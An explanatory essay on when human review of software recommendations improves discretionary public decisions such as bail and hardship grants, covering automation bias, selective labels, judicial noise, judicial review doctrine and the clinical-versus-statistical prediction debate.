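# Human review of discretionary automated decisions: where it works and where it stops working

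## What human review is and what makes a decision discretionary

In human review, a person examines a single automated recommendation or decision and can accept or change it. A judge does this when setting bail with the help of a computed risk score, and a welfare officer does it when signing a benefit refusal that software has proposed. Universities, hospitals and employers also use forms of human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), a survey of 41 such policies, explains that governments like human review because it appears to combine the consistency of software with the flexibility of a person.

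Much of the literature speaks of "human oversight", which is usually a wider thing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include under it a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient, but also a system designer who watches for a decline in a model's accuracy across many patients and eventually retrains it. Only the radiologist is reviewing a case. The designer works on the system as a whole, and can find faults that no single file would reveal, such as a difference in how the system treats two groups. (Green, a little confusingly, uses "human oversight" for the review of single cases alone.)

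### From data to decision

An automated recommendation starts with data about a person, such as a defendant's age and past convictions. Software turns the data into a score, which may be an estimated probability or a total of points. A cut-off then determines which scores lead to which recommendation, such as release or detain. Someone must then turn the recommendation into a decision with legal effect, unless the institution lets the software do that too.

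In 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, began using a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. An officer then decided between custody and rehabilitation. The category the officer saw was the result of selecting relevant data and drawing a series of inferences from them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) to warn against assuming that automation played no part in a decision just because a person took the last step.

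A person can review automated decisions at different points, which differ in what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the person a gate if no decision can issue without them, and a switch if the decision goes out by default and they can only stop or change it. The usual terms are "in the loop" for a gate and "on the loop" for a switch. An officer who must approve each refusal is a gate, even if approval has become routine. If the officer instead has an hour to veto refusals before the system posts them, the officer is a switch. Delay doesn't matter as long as the review happens before release. A supervisor who reads the day's decisions in one batch before release can still change any of them, whereas an auditor who reads them a week after release can only affect how the system treats later applicants.

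In an appeal, human review comes later still, after the decision has taken effect. *Proceduralizing control and discretion* (Koulu, 2020) reports that the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI used a rejected social security claim as an example of review beforehand and a rejected credit card application as an example of review afterwards. On appeal, a person looks at a case only if somebody complains, so an applicant who gives up after a wrong refusal never gets a human review, and an application granted in error is unlikely to be reviewed at all.

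One Dutch agency moved from one end of this range to the other in about twenty years. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the student-grants department once settled each award themselves. They often knew the student and sometimes telephoned to ask how things were going. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. By the early 1980s the officers were still formally responsible for assessing every application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer had decided. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without that step, and a person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection.

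At the button stage, nothing could formally go out without those officers. But Baum and Laux warn that someone in this position, who has to click "approve" on every case and does so without judging it, provides no oversight despite being in the loop.

### Rules, standards and discretion

A decision is discretionary when the rules leave the decision-maker a choice, usually because they list several factors to weigh but give no formula for weighing them. Lawyers distinguish rules, such as "do not exceed 50 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while an official or a court decides what a standard requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that a law's level of detail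 is a separate question. A tax code can run to thousands of pages and still consist mostly of rules.

Bovens and Zouridis observe that law in if/then form translates easily into algorithms and decision trees. They contrast it with law that only lists the interests an official must take into account and weigh. Reformers have long tried to convert everything into if/then form, and Lipsky (1980) explains why they keep falling short in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of officials who deal with the public directly, such as police officers, teachers, judges and welfare workers. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. Police officers, for example, cannot carry a manual for every hostile encounter. Other situations call for a response to the human side of a case. Lipsky notes that uniform sentences might reduce inequities, but people also want the law to respond to the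 circumstances of a particular offence.

Writing more rules does not reliably reduce discretion. In most of the welfare departments Lipsky discussed, the regulations were so long and changed so often that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic ones. Staff then have to choose which of the others to apply, and that choice is itself discretionary. Discretion also varies in degree. An officer on traffic duty, for example, has very little.

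Front-line officials therefore have to treat people alike and also respond to each person's circumstances. Green, following Lipsky, calls this their "essential paradox", because pursuing either aim limits the other and there is no objectively right balance. Koulu finds the same tension in law, which treats discretion both as arbitrariness to restrain and as a freedom to protect. The officials who used to award Dutch student grants show why both attitudes make sense. They could estimate the income of a shopkeeper who kept no proper accounts, which a fixed form could hardly have done, but they also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes.

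A speeding fine and a hardship grant sit near opposite ends of the scale of discretion. Bovens and Zouridis report that under the system the Netherlands introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate and a central agency sends out the fine. A driver who exceeds the limit by 15 kilometres an hour pays a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Before that, a police officer might let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if there was convincing proof that a traffic sign had been missing. Officials had more discretion over the same offence because they had more facts to consider.

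A hardship grant is money for people whom the ordinary rules serve badly, so lawmakers cannot say in advance exactly who should have it. Income matters, but so may illness, debts, dependants, the cause of the crisis and whether a relative could help. Three yes-or-no factors make eight possible combinations, and a committee could settle them all in an afternoon. Fifteen make 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768, and many real factors, including income, are not yes-or-no. Nobody will write a rule for every combination, so decisions that depend on many factors tend to be left to discretion.

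More factors usually mean more discretion, but not always. Lawmakers can adopt a formula that gives every factor a number of points, which leaves the official nothing to choose, however long the list. But they would have to decide beforehand, for every future applicant, how much an illness counts against a savings account, and in a hardship scheme they have left that question to the official.

Software that recommends grant or refusal must combine the factors somehow, so it applies a rule for combining them even if no legislator chose that rule. Bovens and Zouridis argue that system designers have thereby become the new front-line officials, since their definitions and decision trees settle thousands of cases. Designers can also get the law wrong. When they turned the Dutch rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Zouridis,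 van Eck and Bovens later described the same move away from human judgement of each case in organisations that use data science, in *Automated Discretion* (2020).

Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses as one remedy for this rigidity, which let citizens raise circumstances that the algorithms don't account for. An agency that automates its hardship recommendations is therefore using software in the part of the system meant to handle circumstances that software leaves out. It may have good reasons, such as cost and consistency, but it needs to know what its reviewers can add.

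### An agency that gives hardship grants

A hypothetical agency decides 20,000 applications for hardship grants a year. The law lists about fifteen factors that officers must weigh but gives no formula for weighing them. Software scores each application and recommends granting or refusing it. An officer sees the recommendation and the file, then signs a decision, which may differ from the recommendation. No decision goes to the applicant without the officer's signature.

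The agency could want that signature for several reasons. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists a range of roles for a person in this position, from correcting errors to preserving dignity, and four purposes matter most for the hardship officer. The officer may make outcomes more correct, so that the money goes to the right people. The officer may make the scheme fairer by noticing when the software treats some group worse than others without good reason. Applicants may be owed the attention of someone who considers their particular situation, whatever the result. And somebody should answer for the decision when the applicant or a court asks who made it.

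The main question from here on is whether review makes outcomes more correct. Review also has other serious purposes, and it can serve them without improving outcomes. An officer who never improves a decision might still give applicants a hearing and answer for the result. An agency can reasonably pay for review on those grounds, but it should not then describe the officer's signature as quality control.

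### Overrides and automation bias

An override is a decision to depart from the software's recommendation, as when the hardship officer grants what it would refuse or refuses what it would grant. An override can correct a wrong recommendation or replace a right one with a mistake, so the number of overrides alone doesn't show whether review is working. Gaube and colleagues tie the value of review to three conditions: reviewers must be able to detect the errors, they must have the skill to identify them, and the means of intervening must work. The hardship officer has the means to intervene, but it is doubtful whether the officer can detect errors. Someone reviewing a speeding fine can compare the recorded speed with the limit, but there is no such figure for checking a hardship recommendation.

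Reviewers can also fail when the evidence they need is in the file. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to look no further, when other evidence should have prompted doubt. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the system did not flag it. For example, a hardship applicant might enclose a doctor's letter that the software has no field for, and the officer, seeing no warning, never opens it. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation. The software might recommend refusal because of a savings account, and the officer signs the refusal even though a bank statement in the file shows that the applicant emptied the account months ago.

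Operators can defer to a system without being lazy. The EDPS points to operators who trust the system's apparent expertise or feel unqualified to challenge it, especially when the data are complex. Some also fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later turns out to have been right. Experiments have found automation bias even in experienced radiologists, so training in the subject does not guarantee protection against it.

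An officer can agree with the software without showing automation bias, for example by reading the whole file and reaching the same view. Baum and Laux describe a judge who weighs a risk score alongside independent legal reasoning and knowledge of the case, and who could have formed a judgement without the score. They contrast this judge with a hospital doctor whose sense of which patients are in danger has developed through long use of a warning system. The doctor may sometimes override the system, but because the doctor's idea of risk was partly learned from it, the doctor is a weaker check than the overrides suggest.

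The EDPS considers a process to be in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. An agency's records will not show whether this is happening, because an officer's signature looks the same whether they studied the file or glanced at the screen.

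## Deciding what would count as a wrong decision

A reviewer can correct a recommendation only by comparing it with something else, which in a hardship case might be a document in the file, a rule in the statute, or what later happened to the applicant. Sometimes the reviewer has only a personal view of how much each factor should count, and then it is hard to say in what sense the recommendation was wrong. An agency should work out which of these its reviewers will have before it sets up a review.

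### One refusal and four possible mistakes

Suppose a roofer with a back injury applies for a €1,500 hardship grant to clear rent arrears. The software recommends refusal, and an officer opens the file.

The software may be using a wrong fact. For example, its record may show a partner with a wage living in the flat, when a landlord's letter in the file shows that the partner moved out in January. The officer can confirm this mistake in a minute, and any colleague who read the letter would agree. But if the roofer forgot to mention that the partner had left, the file will match the record, and the officer will find nothing wrong without further enquiries.

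The software may also have broken a rule. Suppose the statute requires the agency to ignore a child's disability allowance when calculating income, and the software counted it. An officer who knows the statute can show this too, provided the screen displays how the software calculated income. Some systems cannot show their calculations. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, points out in *AI and Public Law* (2025) that learning algorithms find their own patterns in data and do not show how much each variable explains. The law may also set a standard instead of a rule, such as "of good character", which Sales gives as an example of an evaluative judgement. Two officers applying such a standard to the same file may reach different answers.

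A bad prediction is harder to catch. If the software gave the roofer a 15% chance of losing the flat within six months without a grant, the officer could doubt that figure on the day of the decision but could not show that it was wrong. Even a later eviction would prove little, because about 15 of every 100 people correctly rated at 15% would lose their homes. The agency can test such estimates only on a group. If it followed 1,000 refused applicants whom the software had rated at 15%, and 300 of them lost their homes within six months, the software was underestimating the risk.

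Even if all of that is in order, the officer may still think the roofer should get the money. The injury and two dependent children count in favour of a grant, but the roofer gambled away part of the rent and has a brother who could probably lend something. The officer thinks the software gave the gambling too much weight. No letter or rule could settle whether it did, and neither could an eviction. An eviction would show that the roofer needed help, but not that the roofer had a better claim than the next applicant despite the gambling and the brother.

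A checkable error is a mistake that someone can show without settling how to weigh the factors. The outdated household record and the wrongly counted allowance are both examples. A bad prediction is checkable too, though usually only later and across many cases. A weighing error is a possible mistake in how much each factor counted.

A checkable error and a weighing error can differ very little in practice. If the statute requires officers to consider illness, software that ignores it makes a checkable error. If the software instead gives illness so little weight that it never changes a result, applicants are no better off, but the officer can object only to a weighing error.

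People can also easily mistake a weighing question for a factual one when software makes predictions. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how people label training data, observes that courts use forecasts of reoffending to reach normative judgements about bail and sentencing. Even an accurate forecast doesn't settle how much risk justifies jail. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that any scoring system involves value judgements about which elements matter most, and that scores favour whatever is easy to count. For example, the roofer's arrears are easier to score than the pain because they come with a figure.

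### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a decision depends on a prediction, institutions can often check the prediction against later events only for the people they released, hired or paid. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates this with bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

The following invented figures for 1,000 defendants include the outcomes that a real court could not see.

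| Judge's decision | Would return to court | Would not return | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Detained | 210 | 90 | 300 |

The court knows which released defendants returned (the top row), so it can count 70 mistakes, a failure rate of 10%. It cannot see that it also jailed 210 people who would have returned. It also cannot assume that the detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones, because judges detained them for seeming riskier. In this example, 30% of the detained defendants would have failed to return.

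Suppose a cautious reviewer overrides 50 of the recommendations to release. Ten of these defendants would have missed their hearing and 40 would have returned. The number of wrong decisions rises from 280 to 310, but the review appears to be working because the recorded failure rate falls from 10% to about 9%, or 60 out of 650. The court might still accept that trade if it thought one missed hearing was worse than four needless detentions, so even a task with a measurable outcome requires a judgment about how to weigh the two kinds of error.

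Similarly, the hardship agency can follow up the people it paid, but refused applicants have little reason to stay in touch. Even if the agency traces them, it must estimate what a grant would have changed. A refused tenant may have kept the flat because a relative paid, and a tenant who received a grant may have lost it regardless. An auditor can find an undeserved grant in the accounts but may find no trace of a wrong refusal unless the applicant appeals, so a reviewer who wants to avoid blame has a reason to refuse.

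*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes that where experts consistently reach the same decision, developers can use that decision in place of the missing outcome. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they know something, but if they share a prejudice, the method copies it into the data. An agency with enough money could instead give grants to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse, and compare them with similar people it did refuse. It would then learn what the grants changed, but not whether the change was worth the money.

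### How far competent officials disagree

When an agency has no fact, rule or outcome to check a recommendation against, it may ask what a competent official would have decided. That only helps if competent officials would decide alike. A noise audit tests this by having several professionals judge the same cases separately and measuring how far their answers differ.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein made such audits widely known with their book *Noise* (2021). They asked 828 executives how much they expected similar expert judgements to vary, and the most common answer was 10%, according to a passage quoted by Econlib. Kahneman said in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* that the measured figure among an insurance company's underwriters was 55%. If two underwriters' quotes average €10,000, a 55% difference means that one quotes €7,250 and the other €12,750. The book also cites a sentencing study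 in which two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on an average sentence of seven years, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of its main ideas.

In *Sentence Decisionmaking*, Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) examined why judges' sentences differ. Interviewers gave US federal judges sixteen invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each with seven pieces of information such as the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, the features of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison time. Differences between judges explained nearly as much. Some judges were harsher overall, which explained 21% of the variance. Another 22.8% arose because judges reacted differently to the same feature, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud.

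Kahneman and his co-authors call these different reactions to the same feature "pattern noise" and consider it the largest source of noise in many systems. Since the judges all had the same facts, disagreement about how to weigh them would produce the same pattern in the data. The judges also often disagreed about what a sentence was meant to achieve. When interviewers asked them, more than half named the same aim, such as deterrence or rehabilitation, in only four of the sixteen cases.

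A card with seven facts contains much less information than a real file, and fuller information might have brought the judges closer together. In real caseloads, Anderson, Kling and Stith estimated that the average sentences of two typical federal judges differed by about 17% in 1986–87, and by about 11% in the early years of the federal sentencing guidelines. But averages hide pattern noise, because a judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have the same average as a colleague who does the reverse. The narrower gap also does not show that sentences became more correct.

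Asylum decisions are closer to hardship decisions, since an applicant either wins or loses. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found in *Refugee Roulette* that Colombian applicants in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. TRAC (2025), a research organisation that publishes US immigration court data, reported that grant rates among San Francisco judges ranged from 4.8% to 97.1%. If the judges with the lowest and highest rates had decided the same cases at those rates, they could have agreed on at most 8% of them.

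TRAC reasons that if the government assigns cases within a court at random, as it says it does, judges with enough cases receive about the same share of strong ones. The merits therefore cannot explain large gaps between judges in how often they grant asylum. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, reached a similar result in 2008 after controlling statistically for other differences. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied for asylum on their own initiative were at least four times as likely to win before the most generous judge as before the least generous.

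High agreement among judges would not have shown that their decisions were correct either. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, and lists the Trump administration's dismissals and appointments of judges as one factor. Two judges who each deny 94% of the same cases must agree on at least 88% of them, even if they would grant asylum to entirely different people. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) puts the grant rate at 38.2% in August 2024 and 19.2% a year later. An agency that defined a correct recommendation as one that matched judges' current decisions could therefore have marked the same recommendation right in one year and wrong in another.

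### What agreement implies about accuracy

The hardship agency can find out how often its own officers agree. Suppose it gives the same files to two of them and they reach the same result in 80% of cases. Suppose also that every file has a best answer, grant or refuse, and that each officer finds it with probability q, independently of the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². So

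q² + (1 − q)² = 0.8

This simplifies to q² − q + 0.1 = 0, and q = (1 + √0.6)/2, or about 0.89. There is a second solution, q ≈ 0.11, in which both officers are nearly always wrong, and the agreement rate alone cannot rule it out. If officers do better than a coin toss, each is wrong in about 11% of cases. Over 20,000 applications a year, that would be about 2,250 wrong decisions if officers worked without the software. The same sum for other rates of agreement gives:

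| Cases on which two officers agree | Implied error rate of each officer |
|---:|---:|
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 80% | 11.3% |
| 70% | 18.4% |
| 60% | 27.6% |

The software may do better than this. If it finds the best answer with probability s, again independently, it agrees with an officer with probability qs + (1 − q)(1 − s). If the two agree on 84% of files, s is about 0.94, so the software is wrong in about 6% of cases. Under these assumptions, software that agrees with officers more often than they agree with each other makes fewer mistakes than they do. An officer who ignored the recommendation and decided every file afresh would then nearly double the number of wrong decisions. Working out whether an officer who overrides only some recommendations does harm requires a separate calculation.

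Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Officers who trained together probably share some mistakes, which makes them agree more often, so their true error rate would be higher than 11%. Software that learned from the officers' past decisions may share those mistakes, and would then look more accurate than it is. Even without independence, disagreement in 20% of cases means an average error rate of at least 10%, because whenever two officers disagree about a grant, one of them must be wrong.

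The calculation also treats officers as equally skilled and files as equally difficult. One officer could be wrong in 5% of cases and the other in about 17%, and they would still agree on 80%. If instead half the files were so easy that both officers always got them right, 80% agreement overall would mean only 60% agreement on the other half, and each officer would be wrong in about 28% of those harder files. The agency presumably wanted a person's judgement most on the harder files.

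A deeper objection is that some cases have no best answer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) take this view of university admissions in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. They describe the criteria as incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Their experiment therefore tests whether a different score changes a decision, rather than whether the decision is right.

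Philosophers support this idea with the small-improvement argument. Suppose the agency has money for one more grant and must choose between the roofer and a healthy applicant with heavier debts. If their claims were equal, another €50 of debt should decide the choice. Yet an official who could not choose before will usually still be unable to, which suggests that the claims were never equal and cannot be ranked on one scale. A sceptic can reply that a ranking exists but the official doesn't know it.

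If no best answer exists, disagreement is not a sign of error and the 11% figure measures nothing. But review cannot make decisions more correct either, because an override only replaces one defensible decision with another, and the applicant's result may depend on which officer opened the file. Hardship cases probably fall in between, with several defensible results and some that no official could defend, such as refusing a dying tenant over €20 of savings. A reviewer may be able to recognise an indefensible result without knowing the best one.

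### How courts check decisions they may not retake

Courts have long had to review discretionary decisions without remaking them. In English judicial review, the court asks whether the official followed a fair procedure, stayed within their legal power, considered all the relevant factors and no others, and reached a result within the range of reasonable responses. As Sales explains, it typically does not consider the merits. The test of unreasonableness is named after the 1947 Wednesbury case, in which a cinema company challenged a council's condition that cinemas could open on Sundays only if they kept out children under fifteen. The company lost because the Court of Appeal would not substitute its own view for the council's.

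*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) retells a later case about what an official must find out before deciding. In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, chose to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils for them quickly. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to replace the schools. The House of Lords ruled for the council. Lord Diplock objected that the education secretary had not established whether a reasonably satisfactory selection was possible without the teachers. The judges could say this without deciding whether grammar schools were a good idea.

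Courts are restrained in enforcing this duty to inquire. *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014) held that the authority should mainly decide for itself how far to investigate. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought that it knew enough. But *Balajigari* (2019) confirmed that the wider the discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. The duty may also be growing stricter in some areas. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent immigration detention case with that implication.

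US law makes a similar distinction. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal courts set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety rules, the Supreme Court said an agency fails this test if, for example, it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. Appeals courts also use an abuse-of-discretion standard for many rulings by trial judges.

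Most of these tests are for checkable errors. The main exception is unreasonableness, which lets a court reject how an official weighed the factors, but only in extreme cases.

### How far the courts' method fits software

The hardship officer could use a similar list. Are the software's facts right? Did it count something the law excludes, or leave out something the law requires? Does the agency need more information before it can refuse? Could a reasonable officer refuse at all? In the roofer's case, the officer would correct the household record and remove the child's allowance from income, and might ask whether the brother can help. A second officer could verify each step.

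It is less clear who should then decide how much the gambling matters. Judges leave the merits to officials because the legislature gave officials the choice, but it did not give that choice to the software. Sales explains that an official with discretion must attend to individual circumstances and may not simply approve someone else's decision. English law also forbids an authority to pursue consistency at the expense of the merits of individual cases. An officer who left all the weighing to the software could therefore be failing to do what the statute requires, even if nobody can tell whether the officer weighs the factors better than the software.

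An agency can ease this conflict by openly adopting a policy on how much the main factors should normally count, while letting officers depart from it. Sales notes that courts increasingly accept consistent policies if they allow exceptions for unusual cases. The officer could then check whether the software followed the policy, so some disputes about how to weigh the factors would become errors the officer can identify. The people who adopted the policy would still be responsible for judging whether it is right.

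A reviewer also has less information than a judge. In judicial review, a public authority must explain all the facts relevant to the issues. Software may give the reviewer only a score, or an explanation produced afterwards that doesn't reflect how it reached the score. Courts are already wary of reasons that human officials supply after the event, and Sales argues that they should be equally careful with explanations that software produces afterwards.

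Some of the necessary checks concern the system rather than the applicant. Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty to inquire should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable, depending on how heavily the official relies on it. The legal scholar Paul Craig, whom Huq discusses, questions whether the Wednesbury standard is demanding enough for this. Huq thinks it is, because a decision that relies heavily on a system may be irrational if the authority knows too little about how well the system works. On either view, an officer with one file cannot carry out the inquiry, so the agency would have to do it for the system as a whole and tell its officers the results.

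The reasonableness test has a further weakness when software makes the same judgement thousands of times. An officer could defend refusing one injured applicant who had gambled. But if the software recommends refusing almost every such applicant, the scheme in effect excludes them, even though each refusal might still seem reasonable to the officer who reviews it.

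## Finding out what a reviewer can judge when many factors are combined

The hardship officer suspects that the software gave the roofer's gambling too much weight. To check this, the officer would have to know the value of every factor, how much each one raises or lowers the score, and how the factors change one another's effect, which statisticians call interaction. For example, savings of €2,000 might count heavily against a healthy applicant but hardly at all against someone who must pay for an operation next month.

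If the factors never interacted, an officer with a list of fifteen weights could redo the software's sum in a few minutes. But the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of factors. Five factors form 10 pairs and 10 triples, while fifteen form 105 pairs and 455 triples. Most of these combinations probably don't matter, but an officer can't tell from a single file which ones do.

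### How many variables people can combine

The psychologist Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can handle in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). In each problem, participants had to complete a description so that it matched a bar chart of invented data. A chart might show that people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and that the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A third variable, such as whether the cake has icing, could change the size of that difference. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading this kind of data.

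Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. One comment on the four-variable problems, quoted by the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." In the main comparisons the researchers kept the amount of text and the number of bars as equal as they could, so the quantity of information probably did not cause the decline.

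People may still be able to make sensible decisions that involve more than four factors. Halford's team chose problems that participants could not easily break into smaller steps, but an official usually can break a decision down. With a file, a notepad and enough time, an official can consider income first, then debts, then illness. Experienced people also learn to treat several facts as one. For example, "cannot work" may sum up a back injury, a physical trade and a poor prognosis. There is also no reason to think that most decisions depend on five factors interacting at once.

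Notes help less with weighing the factors. They let an officer carry out a procedure that somebody has already specified, but if nobody has settled how far an illness should offset savings, an officer who writes both down still won't know how to weigh them. An officer who reads the file, sees "refuse" and asks whether it feels right is combining the factors in their head without a procedure, so the limit does apply. Halford said in an earlier statement from the University of Queensland (1998) that overloaded decision-makers typically have all the knowledge and skill they need, but have too much to integrate in a single decision.

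### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have argued about this sort of judgement since Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. Meehl distinguished two ways of combining data about a person, and *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines them. In the clinical method, somebody thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or another fixed procedure produces the answer.

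Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, for outcomes ranging from academic success to reoffending. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas predicted better in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did better than the experts in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8.

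Experts therefore often do about as well as a formula. But an agency that pays reviewers to correct software needs them to outperform it, at least in the cases where they overrule it. Extra information did not reliably give experts an advantage. According to lecture notes from the University of Minnesota, formulas outperformed experts by more in studies that included interviews (an effect size of 0.2, which is conventionally small) than in studies without them (0.07). Training and experience made no measurable difference.

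The formulas do not even have to be good. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared human judges with three crude formulas. The first imitated the judge's past judgements. The second gave each factor a random weight that moved the prediction in the right direction. The third and simplest put all the factors on a common scale and weighted them equally. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

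| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

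Some of these comparisons give the formulas an easier test than others. The judges who predicted grades were graduate students. The 0.19 figure comes from an admissions committee and covers only 23 people, all of them admitted, so it has the same gap as the bail data. But the diagnoses came from 29 clinical psychologists judging 861 patients, and only five of the psychologists beat equal weights.

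Crude weights work because changing the weights changes the scores less than one might expect. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated factors on the same scale. One formula scores people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, so each gives double weight to a different factor. The correlation between their scores is still (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.8.

That is reassuring for someone ranking a thousand applicants, but less so for one of them. If the scores follow a bell curve and the agency pays the top half under each formula, a correlation of 0.8 means that roughly one applicant in five would be paid under one formula but not the other. Most of these people will be near the cut-off. So a dispute about weights can determine whether the roofer is paid, even if it hardly affects how well the scheme predicts need overall.

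Dawes concluded that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". A formula still depends on people to select the factors and to know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, doctors recorded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the features they had recorded did.

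Much of the experts' difficulty comes from inconsistency. People who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. A formula that imitates an expert can outperform that expert because it applies the expert's own policy the same way every time. For 26 of the 29 psychologists, the formula made better diagnoses than the psychologist it imitated.

All this research used an outcome, such as a grade or a diagnosis, to decide who was right. No outcome can show whether factors were weighed wrongly, so the research cannot show that the software's weights are better than the officer's. It does suggest that officers will apply their own weights less consistently than software would.

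Dawes thought formulas were useful even without an agreed outcome, and gave the example of a 1974 dispute in Denver. The police wanted hollow-point bullets, which opponents said caused far worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those points, so nobody had to do both. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it.

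### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes override the formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula.

A broken leg is decisive and easy to verify, but it is missing from the formula because too few people in the data had one for a statistician to estimate its effect. In a hardship case, the equivalent might be an insurer's letter showing that the roofer received €40,000 in compensation yesterday. The officer can see that this changes the answer without knowing how to weigh fifteen factors, and a colleague who read the letter would agree.

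*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 paper by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, reports that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula saw too many exceptions, or "broken legs", and that their wrong corrections outnumbered the right ones. Memory may be partly responsible. Dawes notes that people readily recall the one person who defied a prediction, and give that person more weight than a table of results. An officer who once saw a gambler pay off every debt and find a job may see a resemblance in the roofer.

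People also judge a formula's mistakes more harshly than their own. Dawes knew of one hospital that tried the formula for telling psychosis from neurosis and gave it up because it made obvious errors, even though nobody had ever found a clinician who made fewer.

An agency could ask officers who override a recommendation to name the fact that justifies the override and explain why the software lacked it. An officer could meet this requirement with "the insurer has paid", but not with "seems determined to change". The requirement would not stop every bad override, and whether the remaining overrides do more good than harm depends on how often they are right.

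### Klein's defence of intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein's research on experts at work offers the strongest reason to distrust all of this. Klein and colleagues studied how the commanders of fire crews make good decisions with no time to compare options. Most commanders thought of only one plan, imagined how it would play out, and adjusted it if they foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected them to choose between two. More than ten years of fighting fires had taught the commanders to recognise the situations they faced.

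Nurses in intensive care units for newborn babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular babies and found that some of the signs the nurses relied on were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

If expertise works like this, Halford's limit may not matter much. A nurse recognises a sick baby the way someone notices that a friend looks tired, without adding up variables. The formulas in Meehl's tradition could also have missed the nurses' signs, since nobody had written them down.

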